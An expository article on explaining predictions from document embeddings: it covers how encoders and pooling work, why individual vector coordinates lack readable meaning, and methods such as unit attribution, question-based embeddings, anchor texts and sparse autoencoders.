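# Explaining predictions made from document embeddings by splitting the text into units

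## Document embeddings and what it means to explain a prediction made from one

A document embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a text. Each model produces lists of one fixed length, between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers, whether the text is a tweet or a patent. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. These properties make embeddings convenient inputs for other models. For example, a researcher who has ten thousand abstracts and knows which became highly cited can compute an embedding for each, fit a logistic regression to the embeddings, and predict whether a new abstract will be highly cited. Search engines also use embeddings to find the documents closest to a query.

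Predictions made from document embeddings are often accurate but hard to explain, because no number in an embedding corresponds to a particular part of the text. One way to explain a prediction is to split the document into units (words, phrases, sentences, propositions or sections) and score how much each one contributed to it.

### From text to vector

The encoder is the model that turns the text into numbers. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, per token. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans.

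The token vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation known as attention mixes them. For the token at position i, the layer computes

uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

where hⱼ is the current vector of token j, V is a matrix fixed in training, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one over all j. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so a layer can draw heavily on "river" when it updates "bank" and hardly at all on "the". The layer adds uᵢ to the token's old vector, processes each token a little further on its own, and hands the result to the next layer. After a couple of dozen layers the vector at the position of "bank" carries information from all over the document.

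Models built to generate text restrict this mixing through causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers who turn such a model into an encoder often lift the restriction. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) describes removing the causal mask from every layer of Llama 3.1 and retraining all its weights, so that every token could draw on every other.

The last layer of the encoder still outputs one vector per token, and pooling reduces these to a single vector. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, while first-token and last-token pooling keep only the vector at one end of the text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process for a small open encoder from Google. An abstract of 300 tokens enters as 300 vectors of 512 numbers each, passes through 24 layers of unrestricted attention and comes out as 300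 vectors of the same size. Averaging reduces those 153,600 numbers to 512. A linear map then expands the 512 to 768, and the encoder divides the result by its own length to produce the document vector, z, which always has length one.

The choice of pooling makes little difference to accuracy. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports that, on the previous version of the same encoder, averaging beat even attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. On MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, *Negative Matters* (2025) reports scores of 65.41 for averaging, 64.97 for the last token, and 65.80 and 65.87 for two methods with adaptive weights. Last-token pooling does win consistently when a generative model gets no extra training and is only prompted to sum up the text in one word, so that the final token has to condense everything before it. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tests this setting.

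The choice of pooling method matters more for explanation. Mean pooling gives each of the 300 tokens a direct weight of 1/300 in the average. Last-token pooling uses only the final token's vector, so the other 299 tokens can affect z only through attention.

Both designs are in wide use. One of the most downloaded encoders, the small and fairly old all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has about 260 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. It averages its token vectors, and *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) gives the formula. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* ranks encoders that customers call over the internet by tokens processed over the previous seven days, and has shown Qwen3 Embedding 8B, OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Small and bge-m3 at the top.

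The models that lead benchmarks are larger. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron family ranked first on RTEB, a benchmark of search tasks, as of 30 November 2026. The family's text embeddings come from Nemotron 3 Embed, which uses mean pooling according to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026). Google's larger encoder also uses mean pooling, according to *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* family, which led the multilingual version of MTEB at its release, uses last-token pooling.

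| Encoder | Pooling | Numbers in the document vector |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | mean | 384 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | mean | 768 |
| bge-m3 | first token | 1,024 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | mean | 3,072 |
| Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | mean | 4,096 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | last token | 4,096 |
| harrier-oss-v1-27b | last token | 5,376 |

Because of attention, "the vector of a sentence" can mean two things. Suppose an abstract reads, "The drug failed in mice. In patients it did not." An analyst can encode the second sentence alone to get its isolated vector, which cannot reflect that "did not" means "did not fail." The analyst can also encode both sentences together and average the final vectors of the tokens in the second. This gives the sentence's contextual vector, which can include information from "failed" through attention.

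Because of the same mixing, a final token vector doesn't represent the word at its position well. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* against treating a match between two final token vectors as a match between the two input words, since the mixing may obscure what each word contributed.

### From vector to prediction

The model that predicts from z is the head. In the simplest and most common case it is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and gets a score, the logit:

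logit = b + w·z = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability, and a logit of zero means even odds. Training on the labelled documents sets only w and b and doesn't change the encoder. For a toy embedding z = (0.6, 0.8), with w = (1.5, −2.0) and b = 0.2, the logit b + w·z is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%.

A bag-of-words regression, an older kind of model, is much easier to interpret. It gives each document one coordinate per dictionary word, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, and learns one coefficient for each. Say the model predicts high citation, with a constant of −1.0, a coefficient of 0.9 for "vaccine" and −0.4 for "survey". An abstract that contains both words, and no other word with a coefficient, again gets a logit of −0.5. But here 0.9 is the coefficient of "vaccine" in every abstract.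 Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, read such coefficients as changes in odds: adding "vaccine" to an abstract multiplies the odds of high citation by e^0.9, or about 2.5.

The embedding model's logit also has a weight of 0.9, on the first coordinate of z. That coordinate may depend on every token in the document, and it has no fixed meaning, because applying an invertible linear transformation to the whole vector space would give an equally good encoder. We can inspect the head's weights as easily as the bag-of-words coefficients, but they don't correspond to anything a person can find in the text.

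People accept the loss because word counts are a crude description. "The drug beat the placebo" and "the placebo beat the drug" have the same word counts. Word counts also can't match paraphrases, which is one reason they do relatively poorly on benchmarks, according to Opitz and colleagues. An embedding model can also use a word that never occurred in the labelled documents, as long as the encoder has a vector for it. Dvořáčková and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for newly emerged research topics.

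The other common use of document vectors needs no head. To compare two texts x and y, one computes the cosine similarity of their vectors,

sim(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart. If the encoder has already scaled its vectors to length one, this is just the dot product. The model card from NVIDIA works through an example with the query "How can someone reduce exposure to pollen during allergy season?" A passage of advice on pollen allergy scores 0.80 against it, a passage on eczema 0.11, and two snippets of Python code almost exactly zero. A search engine ranks its documents by scores of this kind.

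### Who needs an explanation

In research assessment, for example, Dvořáčková and colleagues trained word vectors on 225,679 abstracts from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus-related papers. They averaged the vectors within each abstract and fitted a logistic head to predict which papers would be highly cited. They argue that a forecast alone is of little use to an author. Someone who learns that a draft will probably be rejected wants to know what in the draft counts against it.

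The stakes are less obvious in economics, where the vector is usually a control variable. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (Shimizu, 2026) lists examples. One study of gender bias in patent examination uses embeddings of patent texts to hold the quality of the application constant. Another estimates how much faster jobs on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk fill when the pay goes up, with embeddings of the job descriptions as controls. In a typical analysis, one model predicts the pay from the description, a second predicts the filling speed, and the effect is estimated from the differences in pay and speed that the models leave unexplained. Shimizu notes that adding embeddings can change the sign or statistical significance of a result. If that happened in the Mechanical Turk study, a sceptical reader would want to know which part of the job descriptions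 caused the change.

Opitz and colleagues describe search users' need to know why some documents came back and another did not. They add that systems in sensitive fields may have to justify their output, possibly in a legal setting. This affects many people. Microsoft's Bing team plans to build Harrier into its search engine and into services that supply AI agents with evidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*.

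### Three questions about one vector

Explaining an embedding can mean explaining what information the vector holds, why the head gave a certain prediction, or why two documents count as similar. These questions need different evidence, but they are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

Researchers usually study what information a vector contains with a probe, a small model trained to recover some property of the text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the probe is a direction w estimated from the vectors of a set of texts, and a new text with vector h gets the score w·h. A prediction head uses the same formula plus a constant. But a successful probe shows only that the property can be recovered from the vector, not that a prediction depends on it. For example, a probe might distinguish British from American spelling in the vectors of abstracts,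 while the head that predicts citations gives spelling no weight.

Why the head gave its prediction is a question about one document and one head, and it is the question that attribution to units answers most directly. If the citation head is replaced with one that predicts the field of study, different sentences may matter, even though the abstract and its vector are the same.

Opitz and colleagues point out that a similarity score depends on how its two input texts interact, so scores for the features of one text alone cannot explain it. In the pollen passage, the advice to shower after being outside should contribute much more to the passage's similarity to a query about reducing exposure than to one about medication. A full explanation therefore scores pairs of units, one from each text. If the query stays fixed, its vector serves as w, the similarity becomes a head with b = 0, and each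 unit of the passage can have its own score. However, nothing links those scores to particular words in the query.

Even a full set of pair scores shows where the similarity is, but not what kind it is. Opitz and colleagues list several kinds that a single number does not distinguish, including paraphrase, relevance to a question, loose relatedness and mere word overlap.

### Attribution, additivity and faithfulness

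An attribution is a number that represents how much a unit contributed to a prediction or a similarity score. Suppose an abstract has a logit of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 when the sentence "Vaccinated patients died half as often" is removed. One reasonable attribution for that sentence is the difference, 0.7. Other methods would give different numbers, because "contributed" has no single agreed meaning for a model that mixes its inputs.

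Attributions are additive if they sum or average exactly to the score they explain, up to a stated baseline. For example, if an empty text gets a logit of −0.4 and the three sentences of an abstract get attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, these add up to the abstract's logit of 0.8. Scores from deleting one sentence at a time may not be additive. When two sentences report the same finding, removing either one may not change the logit, so both score zero even if the prediction depends on the pair.

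Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If the citation head relies on the phrase "multicentre randomised trial", deleting that phrase might lower the logit from 0.8 to −0.3, while rewriting the sentence about deaths barely changes it. An explanation that highlights the sentence about deaths would then be unfaithful, even though a doctor would find it sensible. A faithful explanation may also look absurd, for example when it highlights boilerplate that the model relies on.

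Dvořáčková and colleagues measure a narrower property, fidelity, which is the share of documents for which the explanation gives the same prediction as the model. Their own word scores reach 100% by construction, because the average of the word logits equals the document's logit. But fidelity only compares outputs, and two calculations can agree on every output while reaching it in different ways. Additivity has the same limitation, since giving each of the three sentences a score of 0.4 also adds up to 0.8 from the baseline of −0.4, regardless of their content.

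## Why single coordinates of a document vector have no readable meaning

Nobody can label the individual numbers in a document vector. Pasin and colleagues, who work on search engines, admit that they do not know what the dimensions mean, why they take the values they do, or whether a system needs them. The main reason is that the axes of an encoder's vector space are close to arbitrary.

### The rotation argument

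Most encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training adjusts the encoder so that the two vectors of a pair have a higher cosine with each other than with the vectors of other texts. The loss, the number that training lowers, therefore depends on the vectors only through their cosines.

Now rotate every vector by the same matrix Q. Rotation changes neither lengths nor angles, so for any two texts

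(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y

and every cosine stays as it was. The encoder could also have produced the rotated vectors itself. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, ends with a linear map, and multiplying the matrix of that map by Q rotates every output. For each rotation there is thus another version of the encoder with exactly the same loss, and nothing in the loss singles out the axes of the version that the developer happened to publish.

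Rotating a linear head's weights along with the document vectors leaves its scores unchanged. For example, the document vector z = (1, 1) and weights w = (2, −1) give a score of 2 − 1 = 1. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves them to z = (−1, 1) and w = (1, 2), and the score is still −1 + 2 = 1.

| Rotation | z | w | Contributions of the two coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 2 and −1 | 1 |
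| eighth of a turn | (0, 1.41) | (2.12, 0.71) | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| quarter turn | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 and 2 | 1 |

All three versions make the same prediction for every document, but the first coordinate raises the score strongly in one, contributes nothing in another and lowers it in the third. Deleting a sentence, however, changes the score by the same amount in all three, because the score does not depend on the choice of axes.

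A linear prediction head allows even more changes of axes than cosine similarity does. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, point out that a linear layer can compensate for any invertible linear map of its inputs, not only for rotations. For instance, doubling a coordinate and halving its weight leaves the score unchanged. They also prove that if a head gives some coordinates a weight of zero, then after almost any such map all its weights are nonzero. A short list of "important coordinates" therefore depends on the axes as well as on the task.

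This affects the choice of regression. Ridge regression keeps weights small by penalising the sum of their squares, which is 5 for w in every row of the table, so it makes the same predictions however the vectors are rotated. The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. That sum is 3 in the first and last rows but 2.83 in the middle one, so the lasso can select different coordinates and make different predictions after a rotation. Shimizu therefore calls variable selection on embeddings fragile and recommends ridge regression or a shallow neural network.

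Schulte and colleagues tested this on 50,000 film reviews, using 768-number vectors from BERT, an older encoder. They simulated a treatment with a known effect on an outcome, and made both depend on whether the review was positive. Unpenalised linear models on the BERT vectors recovered the effect. The lasso left a strong bias, as did random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. The result fits the view that BERT spreads sentiment over many coordinates. However, it does not isolate the effect of rotation, because the main comparison had no ridge regression, and shrinking the weights can leave some bias whatever the axes.

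### Axes that training favours anyway

The rotation argument is only about the loss, but a trained network also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights to reduce the loss. The usual optimiser does not treat all axes alike.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the vectors that pass from layer to layer inside a language model. In theory, the coordinates of these vectors should be no more likely to carry information than random directions, but in real models they are. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the most common optimiser.

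Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight grows. On the first update, this makes the steps for all weights equally large. For example, a gradient of (2, −1) leads to a step proportional to (1, −1), taken downhill. Rotating everything by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (2.12, 0.71), so Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (1.41, 0). The rotated network therefore moves in a different direction, although it initially computed the same function.

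In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared plain gradient descent with Adam on transformers, the type of network behind current encoders. Two copies began with identical outputs and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. They stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention weights were 56% apart. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a language model of 12 million weights whose favoured axes disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

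Some developers also use a loss that favors certain coordinates. Matryoshka training applies the loss to the first part of the vector as well as to the whole, so that users can shorten vectors to save storage. Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding both use it, according to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026). Early coordinates then matter more than late ones, and a rotation that mixes the two raises the loss. But if training applies the loss to the first 256 of 768 coordinates and to all 768, any rotation that mixes only the first 256 with one another leaves the loss unchanged, so the rotation argument still applies within that block.

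The coordinates of a real encoder are therefore not perfectly arbitrary, and some may carry more information than a random direction would. Adam's scaling and the Matryoshka loss can make a coordinate important, but neither makes it correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

### Correlated coordinates and pooled tokens

Even with fixed axes, the weights of a head would be hard to interpret, because coordinates are often correlated. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are nearly equal in every document. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then give nearly the same scores, since each pair sums to 1. Small variations in the training data determine which pair an unpenalised regression returns. Ridge regression gives stable weights close to (0.5, 0.5), but the even split comes from the penalty and doesn't show what either coordinate does.

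Principal component analysis removes the correlation between coordinates by rotating the axes. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The resulting components are ordered by variance, but they have no labels either, since each is a weighted sum of all the original coordinates.

Pooling also hides how each token contributed to a coordinate. Two tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, and so do two tokens with values of 0.5 each. A person who sees only the document vector cannot distinguish these cases or trace a value to one of 300 tokens. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, adds that an average of a model's internal vectors need not match any state the model could reach on a real input. Recent work has recovered input texts from internal states, but Plisiecki notes that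 those results do not apply to averages and projections.

### Classifiers that need fewer than five coordinates

The best evidence that single coordinates might be useful after all comes from *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England paper by Buckmann and Hill (2025). They took 17 sentence classification tasks with two to four classes each, drawn from tweets, film reviews, news headlines, legal questions and central bank statements. They put every sentence in a prompt that stated the task. For irony, the prompt introduced the tweet and asked for a "Yes" or "No" on whether it was ironic. They ran each prompt through Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and kept the 4,096 numbers from which the model predicts the next word. They then classified the sentences with a ridge-penalised logistic regression on these numbers.

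With 100 labelled examples per task, the regression averaged 80% accuracy. Llama's own written answers reached 62%, and those of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, reached 77%.

Buckmann and Hill found this surprising, because 100 examples are very few for 4,096 weights. They calculated how likely a coordinate is to look informative by chance in a small sample. With n examples in each of two classes, a coordinate unrelated to the classes still separates them perfectly with probability 2(n!)²/(2n)!. For five examples per class, that is 1 in 126, so about 33 of the 4,096 coordinates should separate the classes perfectly by chance. The expected number falls below one only with eight or more examples per class.

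They attribute the good results to strong correlations among the coordinates, which mean the regression does not have to find a few good ones among thousands. Across the 17 datasets, the first principal component accounted for 18–56% of the variance, with a median of 23%, and the first ten together accounted for a median of 63%. Regressions on 30 to 50 components often reached the highest accuracy once the training sample was large enough.

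Buckmann and Hill then used the lasso to select a few of the original coordinates and fitted an unpenalised regression to those alone. This generally did worse than ridge regression on small training sets. On larger ones, of up to 200 examples, it often matched or nearly matched ridge regression, often with fewer than five of the 4,096 coordinates.

The prompt accounts for much of the apparent conflict between this result and both the rotation argument and the failure of the lasso on BERT vectors. When a text ends with a question and a request for "Yes" or "No", Llama scores each answer by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that answer. Much of the variation between examples can therefore lie along a few directions related to the answer. A coordinate that contributes heavily to those directions will vary with the answer, and combining a few such coordinates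 can cancel much of the noise.

The results without the prompt support this reading. The median share of the first component dropped from 23% to 10%, that of the first ten dropped from 63% to 39%, and the sparse models became less accurate. Still, the vector contains more than Llama's answer. On clickbait headlines, the written answers were right 68% of the time, while the regression reached 97% after 100 examples. Buckmann and Hill show algebraically that the regression can also use directions that don't affect the scores of the two answer words.

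The sparse result shows that a few coordinates can be enough to predict a label, but it doesn't show that any of them means "ironic" or "clickbait". If the model's answer to the prompt dominates the vector, a few coordinates might do nearly as well after a random rotation, and running the lasso on rotated vectors would show whether they do. The result also comes from single sentences and a prompted generative model. When Buckmann and Hill tried two ordinary sentence encoders, adding the prompt did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. To explain individual predictions, they deleted words and phrases from the text rather than using coordinates.

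### Deleting half of the coordinates

Deleting coordinates is another way to find out what they do. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) deleted a random half of the coordinates from the embeddings of six encoders and tested them on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. The encoders kept 95–98% of their classification performance. Five of the six kept at least 94% of their search performance, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%. Ten random draws gave similar results, so the choice of which half to delete made little difference.

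If one coordinate encoded information about medicine and another encoded information about law, deleting a random half of the coordinates should have ruined some tasks and left others intact, depending on which half was deleted. The results differed little between random draws, which suggests that the information is spread across many coordinates. A dot product over 1,024 coordinates is a sum of 1,024 small terms, and a random half of them usually gives a good estimate of the total.

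Takeshita and colleagues looked for other causes and found that many coordinates slightly lower performance. For the encoder E5-large, deleting any one of 430 of the 1,024 coordinates raised the average classification score. Correlation between coordinates did not explain how much performance remained after the cut. When they trained two encoders and measured them at intervals, the correlation fell, but the share of performance that remained stayed about the same. Coordinates with extreme values did not explain it either.

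Deleting any single coordinate of E5-large changed the average score only in the fourth decimal place, and no encoder had a coordinate that was harmful on all 13 search datasets tested. Whether a coordinate helps or harms therefore depends on the task, so its effect on scores is a poor basis for assigning it a meaning.

How much deleting coordinates hurts performance depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that encoders which take an instruction along with the text could classify well from the first several coordinates, while performance on search and similarity fell steadily as the vectors got shorter. Text generation can be far more sensitive. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half the coordinates from the last hidden vector of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell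 from 76% to about 1%. A model that writes out a solution uses a shortened vector for every token, so errors can build up.

### An informative vector with unlabelled coordinates

The vector as a whole can still have meaning. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, proves that under a simple model of text, an average of word vectors preserves exactly what the document is about.

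In this model there are K topics, and each topic k uses word v with some probability Bᵥₖ. A document has a mixture of topics, with shares θ₁ to θ_K that sum to one, and its author draws every word independently from the blend. Give each word v a fixed vector hᵥ. The average vector of a topic is then cₖ = Σᵥ Bᵥₖ hᵥ, and the expected average over the words of a document is

μ = θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θ_K c_K

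The step from words to topics only regroups a sum, so this holds for any word vectors, even random ones.

Suppose medicine has the average vector (3, 1), economics (−1, 2) and law (0, −2). A document that is half medicine, a quarter economics and a quarter law has the vector (1.25, 0.5). Since the shares sum to one, these two numbers are enough to calculate all three shares, but neither coordinate alone measures the share of medicine. A document that is five twelfths medicine and seven twelfths law has the same first coordinate, 1.25, and differs only in the second, which is −0.75.

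Recovering the mixture takes more than the formula for μ. Freyaldenhoven shows that different mixtures always get different vectors if no topic is redundant, if the mixtures vary enough between documents, and if the word vectors reproduce how often words occur together. The last condition sets the dot product of two word vectors to

hᵥ·hᵤ = P(v, u) / (P(v) P(u)) − 1

where P(v, u) is the probability of drawing the two words together. If "vaccine" and "antibody" turn up together three times as often as they would by chance, their dot product is 2. This number has a plain interpretation, while the coordinates behind it have none, because rotating all the word vectors gives a solution that is just as good.

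For economists who use embeddings as control variables, the theorem means that controlling for the vector is equivalent to controlling for the topic mixture. The vector is therefore a sufficient control only if the mixture captures everything that could distort the estimate. In the patent study from the previous section, an examiner's decision might depend on how clearly an inventor argues. If clarity does not change the mix of topics, the average would not reflect it.

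The model is also much simpler than real text and, like word counts, ignores word order. The exact result holds for the expected average, which short documents match only roughly. Word2Vec, a widely used method for learning word vectors, reproduces the required geometry with some distortion. Modern encoders depart further from the assumptions because they use attention. For them, the theorem gives an idealised picture of how a vector can be informative without labelled coordinates, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

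### Vectors for prediction and vectors for measurement

Whether unlabelled coordinates are a problem depends on what the vector is used for. Plisiecki distinguishes vectors that predict well from vectors that work as scientific instruments, and argues that developers have optimised almost entirely for prediction. A search engine only needs a good ranking, but a psychologist who uses vectors to study how people write about illness needs to know what a difference between two vectors consists of.

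For measurement, Plisiecki asks that distances and directions behave in stable ways, that researchers can trace a direction back to actual language, and that vectors depend more on meaning than on word frequency or punctuation. The paper suggests tests for each requirement. One checks whether annotators who see the words closest to a direction, without being told what it should represent, agree on what it represents. Another compares the similarity of texts that differ in form but not in meaning with the similarity of texts that look alike but mean different things. Agreement with how people organise concepts would be a further advantage. Plisiecki proposes these tests but does not report scores for existing encoders.

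By these standards, Plisiecki prefers older embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, to contextual ones for many purposes. Fixed vectors merge the senses of "bank", but researchers can inspect a direction by listing the words nearest to it. Contextual vectors separate the senses and predict better, but they mix meaning with syntax, capitalisation and the way the encoder splits words into tokens.

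The criteria concern distances and the relations between directions, which stay the same when the whole space rotates, so none of them requires a single coordinate to have its own meaning. In a method that Plisiecki helped to develop, researchers average the word vectors around a concept in each participant's writing and fit a regression that predicts, say, a personality score. They then treat the regression weights as a single direction and interpret it by looking at the words nearest to it. Learned dictionaries of directions apply the same idea to many directions at once.

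## Naming directions in the vector instead of parts of the text

The main alternative to splitting the text into units is to explain a prediction through named properties of the document. The individual axes of the embedding have no readable meaning, so an analyst can compute a second vector whose coordinates have names, or search the original vector for directions that track a property a person can name. The explanation of a citation forecast might then be that the abstract reports a randomised trial, whereas a method that splits the text would highlight the third sentence.

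### Coordinates defined by questions and example texts

In QAEmb (Benara et al., 2024), a language model writes a list of yes/no questions suited to the task, and a model then answers each one for every text. The answers form the text's vector. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024) gives an example with three questions, about whether a text concerns AI, sports or food, in which "Apple is a technology company" becomes (1, 0, 0). A linear head on such a vector is as readable as a bag-of-words regression, because each weight belongs to one question.

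Sun and colleagues found many of QAEmb's questions too generic to separate similar texts. Their own method, CQG-MBQA, first clusters a corpus by its embeddings. For each cluster, it shows a language model some texts from inside, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere, and requests questions that get a "yes" only for the first group. To separate whales and dolphins from sharks and giraffes, it isn't enough to ask whether the animal lives in water or is a mammal, but asking about echolocation works. A filter then tries each question on a sample of texts and computes

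quality = share of "yes" inside the cluster − share of "yes" outside it

It keeps the best questions from each cluster and drops near-duplicates.

Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a search benchmark, would cost about $245,000, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini. They therefore collected the model's answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained a small network for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary document vector. The networks reproduce 96% of the answers and cut the cost to about $41. However, each coordinate is now a prediction from an opaque vector, and the network that makes it may use anything that correlates with the answer.

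LDIR replaces the questions with example texts. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, choose up to 500 anchor texts from 6.8 million sentences by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. Coordinate j of a text t is its cosine similarity to anchor aⱼ:

sⱼ = cos(Enc(aⱼ), Enc(t))

Each coordinate thus measures the document vector along a fixed direction, and the anchor text is that direction's name. These names can be vague. For example, a text could score high on "The seaside at night is very quiet," an anchor in the paper's illustration, because of the sea, the night or the quiet. Wang and colleagues concede that relatedness to a text is less explicit than the answer to a question.

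The comparison includes AnglE, the ordinary encoder that the best version of LDIR runs on. The similarity column gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the search column scores the top ten results out of 100.

| Vector | Coordinates | Similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 |
| QAEmb, with predicted answers | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 |
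| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 |
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 |

Named coordinates reduce accuracy a little on similarity tasks and a good deal on search. BM25, an old formula based on matching words, scores 43.2 on search and beats both question-based methods. The explanations are also long. Sun and colleagues found that both texts in a pair got a "yes" to an average of 449 questions with CQG-MBQA and 1,467 with QAEmb.

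### Sub-vectors trained to match aspects of meaning

S3BERT gives names to blocks of coordinates. Opitz and Frank introduced it in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (2022). They started from Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of who did what to whom. Existing metrics compare two such graphs on one aspect at a time, such as negation, quantities or semantic roles.

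Opitz and Frank assigned a block of the sentence vector to each aspect and left one block for everything else. They trained the encoder with two losses. One makes the similarity of two sentences within a block match the graph metric for that aspect, and the other keeps their overall similarity close to the original encoder's. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the dot products of their blocks, so a similarity score splits into named parts. "The drug failed in mice" and "The drug did not fail in mice" should be close in most blocks and far apart in the negation block.

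In S3BERT, rotating coordinates across blocks would raise the loss, but the coordinates within a block remain unlabelled. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, also object that the choice of metrics is subjective and that the method has to adapt the model. An explanation from S3BERT therefore describes the adapted encoder and does not explain predictions an analyst already has from another encoder.

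### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary leaves the encoder alone and needs no list of aspects. It approximates each document vector z as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_M d_M

Here b is a constant vector, M is usually larger than the number of coordinates, and almost all of the activations cₖ are zero for any one text. The idea is fairly old. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) turned sentence vectors of 500 numbers into sparse vectors of 2,000 numbers.

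Current work mostly uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the directions and the activations together. The first layer computes

c = TopK(ReLU(W(z − b)))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and TopK keeps only the k largest. The second layer adds up the directions as above, and training minimises the squared distance between the result and z. Rotating all the document vectors would rotate the best dictionary with them and leave the activations unchanged, so the activations do not depend on the encoder's choice of axes.

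*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses an analogy to explain why sparsity should favour separate concepts. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement", which is no shorter than having a word for each.

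Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the vectors that the encoder E5-large produced for 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. The autoencoder represented each 1,024-coordinate vector with 32 of its 12,288 directions, which reproduced 93% of the variance. To name a direction, they gave GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences with the highest activations and asked it to identify a common pattern or answer that there was none. Some of the names describe topics, such as the critical reception of media, and others describe form, such as the number 21 or the phrase "there is". One direction activates for Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero, so it represents a string of letters more than a concept.

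Shin and Kim also tested the effect of changing activations. For a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, they set the direction labelled "industrial safety" to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the direction affects the ranking. However, it comes from one chosen query, and it does not show that the label captures everything the direction encodes.

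### From directions to predictions

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that connects such directions to an outcome. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a dataset, uses the lasso to select the activations that best predict the outcome, and has GPT-4o describe what distinguishes texts with high activations from texts with low ones. The earlier warning against using the lasso on raw coordinates applies less here because the activations do not depend on the embedding's axes.

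The label can still be wrong even if the activation predicts well. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then

S(label) ≥ S(activation) − δ

where δ is one minus the lower of the label's precision and recall, divided by the share of texts without the property (the smaller share, if label and activation differ). Suppose the outcome differs by 0.20 depending on whether a direction is active, the label has precision and recall of 0.9, and 95% of texts lack the property. Then δ is about 0.105, and the label itself must separate the outcomes by at least 0.095.

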